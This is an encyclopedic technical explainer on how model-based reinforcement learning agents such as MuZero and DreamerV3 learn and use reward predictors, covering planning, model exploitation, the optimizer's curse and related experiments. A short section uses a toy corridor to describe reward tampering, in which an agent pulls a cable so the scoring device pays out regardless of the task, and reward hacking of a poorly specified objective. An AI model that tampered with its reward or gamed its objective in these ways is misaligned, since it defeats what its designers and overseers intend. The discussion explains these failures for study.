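# Learned reward predictors in model-based agents such as MuZero and Dreamer

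## Reward, reward predictors and planning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number it receives after each action. Some agents also learn a network that predicts this number, and then use the predictions to choose actions or train on them. MuZero, an agent that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, searches through predicted futures before it moves. Dreamer, a family of agents that has learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, trains its behaviour inside predicted futures. Both optimize a learned estimate of reward, which has errors. How much the errors matter depends on how the agent uses the estimate and what data it collects afterwards.

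### A corridor with two coins

In a simple example, a token starts on square 2 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. Each move takes the token one square left or right. Square 1 holds a coin worth 1, square 5 holds a coin worth 2, and the game ends when the token reaches either coin.

The state is the situation the agent is in, here the square under the token. An action is a move, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After every move the agent receives a reward signal, a number that is 0 on most moves and 1 or 2 on the last. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Whether that rule belongs to the agent or the environment is partly a matter of convention. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes a general agent that computes reward internally by comparing its state with its goal, but in his standard formal model the environment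 sends the signal. MuZero and Dreamer fit the formal model, since the game supplies the reward and a network learns to predict it.

The return adds up the reward signals from now to the end of the game, shrinking each later one by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, stepping left at once gives a return of 1, while walking right gives 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, since the agent reaches that coin on its third move. With γ = 0.5, walking right gives only 0.5, so stepping left is better.

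The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state onward. Under best play with γ = 0.9, squares 4, 3 and 2 have values of 2, 1.8 and 1.62. Moving from square 3 to square 4 pays nothing, yet square 3 is worth 1.8, because value counts everything that follows and reward counts one step. Bellman's equation links them:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state s is the maximum, over the available actions a, of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′.

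### Learning from reward and learning to predict it

Model-free agents learn values or a policy directly from experience, without learning the rules of the game. One standard method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the stored value of a state after each move:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward signal and η is a step size. Start with every value at 0, set η to 0.5, and walk the token right. In the first game only square 4 changes, from 0 to 1, because only the last step pays. In the second game square 3 rises to 0.45 and square 4 to 1.5. The worth of the coin spreads backwards, one game at a time. (Agents that must pick actions usually store a value for each pair of state and action, and take the action with the highest.)

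Reward affects an agent like this only during training, when it changes the stored numbers or the weights of a network. Once training stops, the agent would keep walking right even if someone removed the coin. It has no separate estimate of the reward for the next step.

Model-based agents have a model, which in reinforcement learning means a transition rule, which gives the next state, together with a reward function (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). When the agent learns both parts from data, the result is called a world model. Its reward predictor, also called a reward head or reward model, takes a state and an action and estimates the next reward. It is trained to match the recorded rewards. In the corridor example, the predictor has six numbers to learn, one for each of the two actions on each of the three inner squares. MuZero and Dreamer observe screens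 or game boards, so they first compress what they observe into an internal vector, the latent state, which the predictor takes as input.

The main attraction of model-based agents is that they can learn from less data. Murphy notes that strong model-free agents need millions of frames to learn Atari games that people pick up in minutes, and that OpenAI's robot hand needed 100 years of simulated experience to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An agent with a decent model can practise without playing the real game.

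### Searching at the moment of decision, or training on imagined games

An agent can use the predictor at the moment of decision. From the current state it simulates sequences of moves (each simulated sequence is a rollout), scores them, takes the first move of the best one, and starts again from wherever it lands. Search rarely reaches the end of the game, so the score of a plan of d moves usually adds a learned value estimate V̂ at the point where the simulation stops:

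predicted return = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r̂ᵈ⁻¹ + γᵈV̂

The hats mark predictions. With two actions and ten moves there are up to 1,024 plans, so in larger games an agent such as MuZero searches only a fraction of them.

Dreamer instead runs its current policy inside the world model, collects the predicted rewards, and improves the policy on this imagined experience with an ordinary model-free algorithm. When acting, the agent uses the policy's output directly.

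Murphy calls these two approaches decision-time planning and background planning. He says decision-time planning has one clear advantage: the agent can learn the world's dynamics from data without rewards, then plan for any reward function supplied later. It is slower, however, because the agent must run a new search for every move. An agent that searches again after each move can use new observations to correct its estimate of the current state, but not a wrong reward estimate, which also affects the next search. An agent that trains on imagined games builds the same wrong estimate into its policy's weights, where it stays until more training removes it.

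### Model exploitation and reward tampering

Suppose that after a few games the predictor makes a single error: it outputs 0.5 for the step left from square 4 to square 3, when the true reward is 0. A planner with γ = 0.9 and no limit on moves will then prefer walking to square 4 and stepping back and forth between squares 4 and 3 to collecting either coin, because it predicts a reward of 0.5 every second move. The predicted return of this plan from square 2 is 0.81 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), about 2.13, compared with 1.62 for the better coin. Its true return is 0.

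Model exploitation occurs when a plan or policy earns a high predicted return because the model is wrong, and does worse in reality. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that optimization algorithms "naturally" exploit any inaccuracy that raises predicted performance. A planner can do this just by comparing predicted returns and choosing the largest.

Suppose the predictor has been repaired, but the game now has a loose cable on square 3. If the agent pulls it, the scoring device gives a reward of 10 on every move from then on, whatever the token does. An agent that has seen this happen will correctly predict 10. Pulling the cable is reward tampering, which means that the agent changes the process that produces its reward, or the inputs to that process, instead of doing the task.

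People call both model exploitation and tampering "exploiting the reward", and the behaviour can look equally silly from outside, but more data affects them in opposite ways. With more experience of the shuttle between squares 3 and 4, the predictor learns that it gives no reward and the planner stops favouring it, whereas more experience of the cable strengthens the prediction of 10. A better reward predictor therefore fixes model exploitation but, if anything, helps tampering.

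Reward hacking is a related failure in which the designer writes a reward function that doesn't capture what they wanted. Murphy's example is Nick Bostrom's imagined factory that turns the whole world into paperclips because its objective left out everything else that mattered. In the corridor, a designer who wants the token to make progress might give a reward of 0.5 for every visit to square 4. The agent would shuttle there too, even with an accurate predictor and an untouched scoring device.

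### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

An error like the one in the table is close to certain when an agent has many plans to choose from. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value and pick the top one. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because a project is more likely to rank first if its value is overestimated. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

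The same arithmetic extends to a planner with more options. The chance that all N errors fall below x is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one does. For 1,000 plans that chance passes one half at about x = 3.2, so the top estimate is as likely as not to exceed 3.2. On average, the best-looking plan appears to be worth about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000, although every plan is worth 0. This overestimate grows slowly (it is just under 5 for a million plans) but without limit, and a stronger search increases it. This is one way to understand the finding in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the best way to exploit a learned model can be to exploit it incompletely.

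Disappointment is not the same as loss, however. If every plan is worth 0, the agent that picks an overrated one is wrong about its prospects and gives up nothing. To lose something, it needs plans of different worth and errors large enough to reorder them. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, with the errors as before. (The original article had understated the disappointment, at 0.22 where the correct figure for a gap of 1 is 0.54.)

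| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. When the best option is better than the next best by 1, the choice is still wrong 27% of the time, and each wrong choice is worth at least 1 less than the best option.

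### Where real agents depart from the calculation

Plans in a world model share steps, so they also share errors, whereas the calculation treats each plan's error as independent. In the corridor, for example, all the plans use the same six reward estimates. Sharing can reduce overestimation. If half the variance of the errors is common to every plan, that half raises all the scores together, and the expected overestimate among 1,000 plans falls from 3.2 to about 2.3. But a plan can also repeat a step whose reward is overestimated, as the shuttle does. With γ = 0.9, independent errors of standard deviation 1 at every step of a very long plan mostly cancel and leave the predicted return off by about 2.3, while an error of +1 repeated at every step adds 10.

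The errors also vary in size, because a network is usually accurate near its training data and unreliable away from it. Murphy warns that a policy may query the model in states for which the agent has no data. Suppose 200 plans are all worth 0, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 100 plans through familiar states and 1 for the 100 through unfamiliar states. The highest predicted value will be about 0.25 among the familiar plans and about 2.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the search will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan.

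Probably the most important limitation of the calculation is that it describes a single choice, while most agents go on learning. The agent that shuttles between squares 3 and 4 expects a reward of 0.5 each time but receives 0, so training lowers the estimate. The estimate doesn't have to reach 0, because once it falls below 0.38 the coin on square 5 looks better and the agent stops shuttling. Murphy therefore recommends that agents alternate between learning the model and learning the policy, so that the policy's mistakes supply the data that corrects them.

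This repair works in only one direction. Suppose the predictor outputs 1 for the final step onto square 5, when the true reward is 2. The planner then values the walk right at 0.81, goes for the near coin instead, and never takes the step that would reveal the error. The agent loses 0.62 every game, even though its model is accurate about everything it does and its policy is the best available inside that model. Murphy reports a theorem that leaves room for this failure. If the model is accurate on the states that the policy visits, and no other policy does much better inside the model, then the policy is near-optimal in reality, up to a bound that depends partly on how well the model reproduces the path of the truly best policy. The analysis assumes a known reward function. Murphy calls it trivial to learn that function too. This seems fair as a remark about the proof, but a learned reward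 function introduces errors like the one on square 5.

A little optimism about reward might help an agent learn, because overestimates lead it to collect the data that corrects them and underestimates don't. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020), a comparison of agents that learn from images, raises this possibility, but its own test gives it little support. The experiment trained several models of a simulated running cheetah on low-reward states only, then checked their predictions on high-reward ones. The best-performing agents had models that were pessimistic about the high-reward states. Another model extrapolated well but led to poor performance, probably because it was too optimistic, according to the paper. The test covered only one task and measured prediction on a fixed dataset, so it can't separate the benefit of exploration from the harm done by wrong predictions.

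## MuZero: predicted reward in a tree search

MuZero, a DeepMind agent, plans each time it chooses an action. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched ahead using the actual rules of Go, chess or shogi. MuZero runs much the same search without the rules, so every number that the search compares is a learned estimate. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that it matched AlphaZero at all three board games and beat the strongest earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. Errors in its predictions evidently did not ruin its performance, partly because of what the model learns from and partly because of where the search is concentrated.

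### Three functions and three targets

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the agent's observations (in Atari, the last 32 screens and the actions that went with them) into a latent state s⁰. The dynamics function g, which contains MuZero's reward predictor, takes a latent state and an action and outputs the reward for that step and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a policy p (a probability for each action) and a value v. To look several steps ahead, MuZero applies g repeatedly to its own output, without using new observations.

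For training, MuZero draws a position from a stored game, encodes it with h, and runs g forward for K = 5 steps along the actions that it actually played. At each step it compares its predictions with three targets:

loss = Σₖ [lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to 5, although there is no reward to predict at k = 0, and the last term discourages large weights. The reward target u is simply the reward that the game paid at that step. The policy target π is the share of visits that each action received when MuZero searched from that position. The value target z, in Atari, adds up the next ten recorded rewards and then the search's own estimate ν of everything after them:

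zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

MuZero's reward predictor gets training targets only for moves the agent plays. For any other move, the predicted reward depends on how the network generalizes from the moves that were played.

Predicted rewards also affect the value function through its training target. The search estimate ν is computed partly from predicted rewards, and with the Atari discount of 0.997 it enters the target with a weight of 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.97. An overestimated reward beyond the ten recorded steps can therefore enter the value function almost undiminished and stay there until later games replace the prediction with a recorded reward.

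Atari games give rewards of very different sizes, so MuZero predicts a set of probabilities over the whole numbers from −300 to 300 on a compressed scale, which grows roughly like the square root of the reward. This makes training more stable, but the same error on the compressed scale becomes a larger error in points when the reward is large. An error of 0.1 on that scale is about 0.2 points when the true reward is near 0 and about 2 points when it is near 100.

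In Go, chess and shogi, by contrast, no move before the last earns a reward, so Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward term from the loss and use the final result (−1, 0 or 1) as the value target for every position. The search therefore relies on the value function alone to judge how good a position is. A search in Go can still overrate a position, but predicted rewards cannot mislead it, and the value targets contain no search estimates.

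### Value equivalence

MuZero's loss includes only rewards, values and policies, so the latent state can take any form that helps to predict them. It does not have to resemble the game, and MuZero does not have to reconstruct the screen from it. As Rawat points out, the next latent state has no target of its own.

This aim is called value equivalence. Informally, a sequence of actions that starts from a given real state should collect the same total reward in the model as in the game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal definition, which is due to Christopher Grimm and colleagues. The definition uses a set of policies Π and a set 𝒱 of functions that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent of order k if, for every policy in Π and every function v in 𝒱, it correctly predicts the sum of the discounted rewards from k steps under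 the policy and the discounted v of the state where those steps end. As k goes to infinity, v drops out, and the model has to give each policy in Π its true value. Grimm and colleagues call this proper value equivalence.

Suppose the corridor from the earlier example had a picture on the wall that changed colour with every move. The appeal of a value-equivalent model is that it could ignore the picture. Rawat, using a term from economics, calls such a model deliberately misspecified, because it can predict value correctly even though its predictions of what the agent will see are wrong.

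However, whether a model is value equivalent depends on the choice of Π. The faulty corridor predictor, which outputs 0.5 for the step left from square 4, is value equivalent for the policy of always walking right, because that policy never takes the step. It is not value equivalent for the policy that shuttles between squares 3 and 4, which a planner may consider. Planning in the model is guaranteed to find the policy that is best in the real environment when Π contains every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues proved that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. But MuZero trains on its own games, so in practice the model is tested on a narrow set of policies.

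### Selection, expansion and backup

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree. The root is the latent state of the current position, each edge is an action, and each node below the root is the latent state that follows. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and each simulation adds one node. Every edge stores a visit count N, a mean value Q, a prior P (the policy network's probability for the action), the predicted reward and the next latent state.

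A simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √n / (1 + N(s, a)) · [c₁ + ln((n + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here n is the total number of visits to all actions at that node, c₁ is 1.25 and c₂ is 19,652. The second part of the score is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions with a high prior and few visits. Since Atari scores have no fixed range, MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

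When the simulation reaches an edge that no earlier simulation has taken, MuZero expands the tree. It calls g once to get the reward and the next latent state, then f once to get the priors and value for that state. It stores these results, and later simulations that take the same edge look them up.

The simulation then backs its result up the path. At the root this result is the predicted return of the path, with the value v of the new node at its end, and MuZero averages it into the mean value of the edge that the path took first. Edges further down get the same kind of estimate, counted from their own position. (The update rule as Schrittwieser and colleagues print it leaves out the reward on the edge itself, which looks like a slip in the indices.)

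For a two-step path with a discount of 0.9, predicted rewards of 0 and 1, and a value of 2 at the end, the estimate at the root is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. If the predictor overestimates the second reward by 1, the root estimate rises by 0.9, to 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.42, because only the discount reduces the error.

Averaging reduces this effect somewhat. If ten simulations pass through the first edge and four of them continue along the overrated one, the mean value of the first edge rises by 0.36 instead of 0.9. But all four simulations use the same stored reward, so its error does not cancel out, as errors in the values of four different end positions might. The overrated edge's inflated Q also makes the search choose it more often, which raises its share of the average.

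After its simulations finish, MuZero chooses a move based on visit counts rather than estimated values. It samples each action with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count and T is a temperature. In Atari, T falls from 1 to 0.25 during training, which makes the most visited action increasingly likely to be chosen. An action with no visits is never played, whatever reward the network would have predicted for it.

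### How the policy prior limits exploitation

When a node has 50 visits and no simulation has tried one of its actions, that action's Q is 0, so its score is just the bonus. The square root of 50 is 7.07 and the bracketed term in the formula is about 1.25, so a prior of 0.01 gives a bonus of about 0.09. A prior of 0.6 would give about 5.3, which is higher than any rescaled Q, so the search would have tried the action much earlier.

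Suppose now that another action has a prior of 0.6, has received all 50 visits, and has a rescaled Q of 0.5. Its score is about 0.6, so the search keeps choosing it over the untried action, which has a score of 0.09. The untried action would get its first visit only after about 1,500 visits to the node, and an Atari search has 50 simulations. Even if the predictor badly overrates this action's reward, the error does not affect the search, because MuZero computes the reward only when a simulation first takes the edge.

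The protection ends once the search visits the action. If that first visit returns the highest value in the tree, the action's rescaled Q is 1 and its score is about 1.04, against 0.6 for the favourite, so the search will return to it repeatedly. In board games, MuZero adds random noise to the priors during training so that the search occasionally visits unlikely moves.

The prior also offers little protection at the beginning of training, when the policy network has no preferences yet. With two actions at 0.5 each, a search of the corridor would soon find the imaginary reward for the step left from square 4, and MuZero would have to play the shuttle to correct it. Later on, the visit shares from past searches have trained the prior, and it concentrates on moves that the agent has played many times, which are also the moves whose rewards the predictor has seen many times. The guard works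 because the same games produce both the prior and the accurate predictions. (An agent that trains on a fixed set of recorded games has the guard without the correction.)

In chess, AlphaZero used the rules to block illegal moves throughout its search tree. MuZero blocks them only at the root, where it can consult the real game. Deeper in the tree, it can in principle consider any illegal move, although its training games contain no examples of what follows one. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this does no harm because the policy network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in those games.

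The guard can also keep the search from finding good moves. The search may pass over an action with a prior of 0.01 even if its predicted reward is high and accurate.

### Longer searches

If a search mainly exploited errors in the learned model, giving it more time should make the agent play worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in Go by letting MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per move, after training it with searches of about 0.1 seconds. It still kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules.

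More search helped much less in Atari than in Go. The agent had trained with 50 simulations per move, and its average score across the 57 games rose until about 100 simulations, levelled off and then fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model is less accurate than the Go model. The absence of predicted rewards in Go may also contribute, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without search. This result bears on whether MuZero aims at reward.

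An average over 57 games can hide larger drops in some of them. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained smaller MuZero agents on five games and varied the number of simulations. More search helped in 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row). It made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance declined once the search reached thousands of simulations.

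To see what the model predicted, Guei and colleagues added a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into pictures of the game. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards stayed mostly correct for several steps and blurred after about 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated faster, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout often disappeared. Errors were larger in positions from early in training that the final agent no longer visited. In a Gomoku search tree, the decoded boards were blurred after an illegal move such as placing a stone on an occupied point.

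Guei and colleagues attribute the agent's good play to the search averaging the values of different positions, which partly cancels their errors. The measurements support this for Go, where averages over 15 or 30 unrolled positions were much closer to the truth than single values. In Pong, averaging changed nothing because the model's values were consistently too high or too low. Guei and colleagues also argue mathematically that search still converges on the best action, but they assume that the errors average out to zero. A reward that the model always overrates violates this assumption, and this case matters most for model exploitation.

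They also measured the reward predictions separately in the Atari games. In Pong the errors came in regular spikes, because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong moment. Such errors are probably harmless to a planner, because with a discount of 0.997, moving a point one step earlier changes its contribution to the return by 0.3%.

### How accurate the model is for unfamiliar plans

He and colleagues tested the guard more directly. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent's network at several points in training. They measured error by comparing the sum of discounted rewards that the game gives for a sequence of actions with the sum that the model predicts for the same sequence. Neither sum includes a value estimate at the end, so the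 comparison tests the reward predictor itself, run on latent states that the model has also predicted.

The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact over one or a few steps but got steadily worse over longer horizons, up to the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) unrolled in training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

He et al. then ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, and of 4 actions in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three games, less likely sequences had larger errors in predicted reward. This trend seemed to strengthen with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

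Another test used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the policy from a different stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents later learned, so searching with those models can't reveal that the later policies are better. This effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because 5 steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

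To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues removed the value network and estimated the value at the end of each simulated path by playing random moves inside the model. They searched with both the trained prior and a uniform prior that treats all actions alike, and they compared the learned model with the real game as a simulator. With the uniform prior, search in the learned model gave some useful guidance in Cart Pole, though far less than search in the real game, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the trained prior, search in the learned model improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than search in the real game did, and it brought no improvement in Breakout.

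They also compared the paths that the two kinds of search took in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. The search with the trained prior stayed closer to the actions that the policy network preferred, and the model predicted rewards more accurately along its paths. This is the clearest evidence that the prior steers the search towards paths where the model is reliable.

The test ends each path with random moves, which take the model into unfamiliar situations. A normal MuZero search uses a value network at that point, so the test is harsher. The error measure also ignores whether the model's estimates are too high or too low, so it can't show why the search failed with a uniform prior. Overrated plans may have attracted the search, which would be model exploitation and is what the optimizer's curse would suggest, or the model may have underrated good plans. He and colleagues limit their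 conclusions to MuZero's original loss, since agents with additional training signals may learn more accurate models. They suspect that the learned model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent policies and values, and that planning adds only limited improvement.

### What the search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already separated three uses of search in MuZero: supplying better training targets, choosing better moves during training and so producing better data, and choosing moves in the final test. They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and simulated robots. They scored performance on a scale where an untrained network is 0% and full MuZero is 100%.

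| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7% |
| Training targets and choosing moves in training | 90.3% |
| All of these and choosing moves in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit thus comes during training. In a separate comparison, search at test time added a median of 7.4 percentage points, and only Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm) depended on it strongly. Deep trees also mattered little. Limiting the search to two steps during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. An agent that gains so much from shallow searches has fewer chances to exploit errors far from the root, and its real moves keep providing corrections.

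Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents bigger searches than they had trained with. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the normal setting. They tentatively attribute the drop to errors that compound along a path. Replacing the learned model with the real game improved the median by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator had information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts stop being edible.

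Their most instructive experiment replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before going deeper and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the search used the real game's rewards and transitions and only the value function was learned. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five steps of this search try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy network.

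A perfect reward predictor would therefore not have prevented the agent's failure. The value function was unreliable for positions after unlikely moves, and a search without the prior tends to pick those moves, as with the unfamiliar plans in the earlier calculation. MuZero's prior guards against overrated values as well as overrated rewards, and this evidence suggests it is at least as important for values.

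Hamrick and colleagues found similar evidence in a small version of Ms. Pacman, where they trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. With the learned model, search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, but larger searches hurt performance badly. When the real game replaced the learned model, performance did not decline until 3,125 simulations. The better model delayed the decline, but the faults in the value function and the prior remained.

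### A biased loss when outcomes are random

The dynamics function in the original MuZero is deterministic, so a given latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state. MuZero's loss is flawed for a model that draws the next state at random, which would seem a natural choice for the many environments that involve chance.

Suppose a move leads with equal probability to position A, from which the agent will earn 0, or position B, from which it will earn 10, and the model reproduces these probabilities perfectly. In training, one position is sampled from the model and another from the game, and the loss compares the value of the model's position with the return the agent earned from the real one. Because these positions differ half the time, the value function minimizes the average squared error by learning a value of 5 for both A and B, even though the model is perfect.

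The loss can also be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. If A and B are still worth 0 and 10, the correct model has an average squared error of 50, because its outcome differs from the game's half the time and each mismatch adds a squared error of 100. A wrong model that always leads to a third position worth 4 has an average squared error of only 26. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the wrong model, which values the move at 4 when its true average is 5.

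Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-AC*, proved that this bias exists and described it as a problem with stochastic environments. They tested it on a simulated running humanoid by adding noise to its actions. At high noise levels, an agent with MuZero's loss did no better than a baseline whose model ignored value, while a related loss that compares two value estimates did better.

Two years later, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the claim. The bias depends on whether the model is random, not on whether the environment is. A deterministic model uses a single next state for both A and B, and its learned value of 5 is the correct average. The paper proves that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the expected value one step ahead even in a random environment,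 though training may fail to find such a model. The original MuZero therefore does not have this bias, and the weak results with noisy actions may have had other causes.

For stochastic models, a proposed correction estimates the spread of the model's own predictions from several draws and subtracts it from the loss. This fixes the model's training, but the value function still needs an ordinary temporal-difference loss on real states, because the corrected loss gets only the average value right, not the value of each position. In tests on 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. These tests used the true reward function, so they measure only errors in transitions and values. In seven harder tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the correction clearly helped the humanoids and made less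 difference for the dogs.

On the dog tasks, stochastic models did better than deterministic ones, even though the simulator was deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that stochastic models make it harder for a learned value function to exploit errors in the model. A plan that looks good only because of one precise mistake in the model tends to lose its advantage when the predicted states vary. On the humanoid tasks, however, deterministic models did best overall.

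*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero's way of learning latent states in a standard control theory problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost to minimize. The learner predicts costs and values from a history of observations and actions and, like MuZero, uses only those predictions to learn how the latent state changes. The setting has no tree search. The actions in the data are random noise and don't concentrate on a few plans, so the learner avoids the narrow experience that made MuZero's model unreliable in the experiments of He and colleagues.

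## Dreamer: a policy trained on predicted reward

Dreamer relies on a policy network, called the actor, instead of searching before each move as MuZero does. The actor learns from short games simulated by the agent's world model. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, from Atari games and simulated robots to finding diamonds in Minecraft.

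### The recurrent world model

DreamerV3's world model works through a game one step at a time:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

r̂ₜ, ĉₜ, x̂ₜ = predictions from (hₜ, zₜ)

The encoder q samples a compressed code z for each new observation x, such as a screen. The recurrent network f keeps a running memory, the vector h, which it updates from the previous h, the previous z and the last action a. The dynamics predictor p samples a guess ẑ of the current code from h alone. Three more networks use the latent state, which is h and z together, to predict the reward r̂, whether the game continues (ĉ), and the observation itself. An imagined game has no observations, so the model uses ẑ in place of z.

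Dreamer's reward predictor takes as input the latent state that the action led to, in which h carries the information about the action. MuZero's dynamics function instead takes the action as a separate input. In the corridor, Dreamer's predictor would use the state "on square 3, having just stepped left" to predict the reward for stepping left from square 4.

The model trains on recorded sequences. One part of the loss makes the three predictions match the recorded reward, end of the game and observation. Another part brings ẑ and z closer, so the imagined codes resemble those that real observations produce.

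The continuation prediction affects the return as much as the reward does. The game ends when the token steps onto square 5, so nothing after that step should count. Suppose the continuation predictor outputs 0.5 instead of 0, and the agent values the non-existent next state at 2. With γ = 0.9, the step then appears to be worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.9, even though the predicted reward of 2 is correct.

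Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signals shape the latent state, which matters because the reward predictor can't use anything that state leaves out. On 14 tasks, they blocked the learning signal from either rewards and values or the reconstruction of observations, and found that Dreamer's performance depends mostly on reconstruction. MuZero's latent state, by contrast, is trained only on rewards, values and policies. The drawback of reconstruction is that the model also has to represent details that don't matter for the task. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) replaced the backgrounds of simulated robot tasks with unrelated videos and found that DreamerV3 concentrated on the background. Their own variant, which predicts values and past actions instead of reconstructing the screen, performed better.

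### Imagined games and the λ-return

Each training update begins with latent states from recorded games. From each state, the actor samples an action and the model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. This repeats for 15 steps. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of the same work, give a batch size of 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 recorded states. If each state starts a rollout, as Burchi and Timofte describe, one update uses 15,360 imagined steps. In Atari, DreamerV3 updates once every 32 moves, so the actor trains on about 480 imagined steps for each real one.

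A second network, the critic, learns the value function. Both networks learn from the λ-return, which mixes the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

Rₜ = r̂ₜ₊₁ + γĉₜ₊₁[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r̂ₜ₊₁ is the predicted reward for action aₜ, and v is the critic's value. At the last imagined state, R is simply v. With λ = 0, the return uses one predicted reward and then relies on the critic. With λ = 1, it uses all 15 predicted rewards first. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95. (The indices follow Burchi and Timofte. The 2025 paper prints the current step's reward and value on the right-hand side, which, taken literally, would credit an action with a reward that came before it.)

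The actor's update then computes the advantage, R − v, by subtracting the critic's value for each state from the λ-return after the action sampled there. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. When returns vary widely, the update divides the advantage by their spread so that games with high scores don't cause very large changes to the policy. A small bonus for random behaviour keeps the actor exploring.

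DreamerV3's 15-step rollouts are short compared with the roughly 333 steps over which rewards matter at its discount of 0.997. In a game that gives a reward of 1 on every step, the return is about 333, of which the first 15 rewards contribute less than 15 and the critic has to supply the rest. Short rollouts limit how far imagined states can drift from real ones, but not how far reward errors can spread, because the critic learns from the same predicted rewards and passes their errors on to other rollouts.

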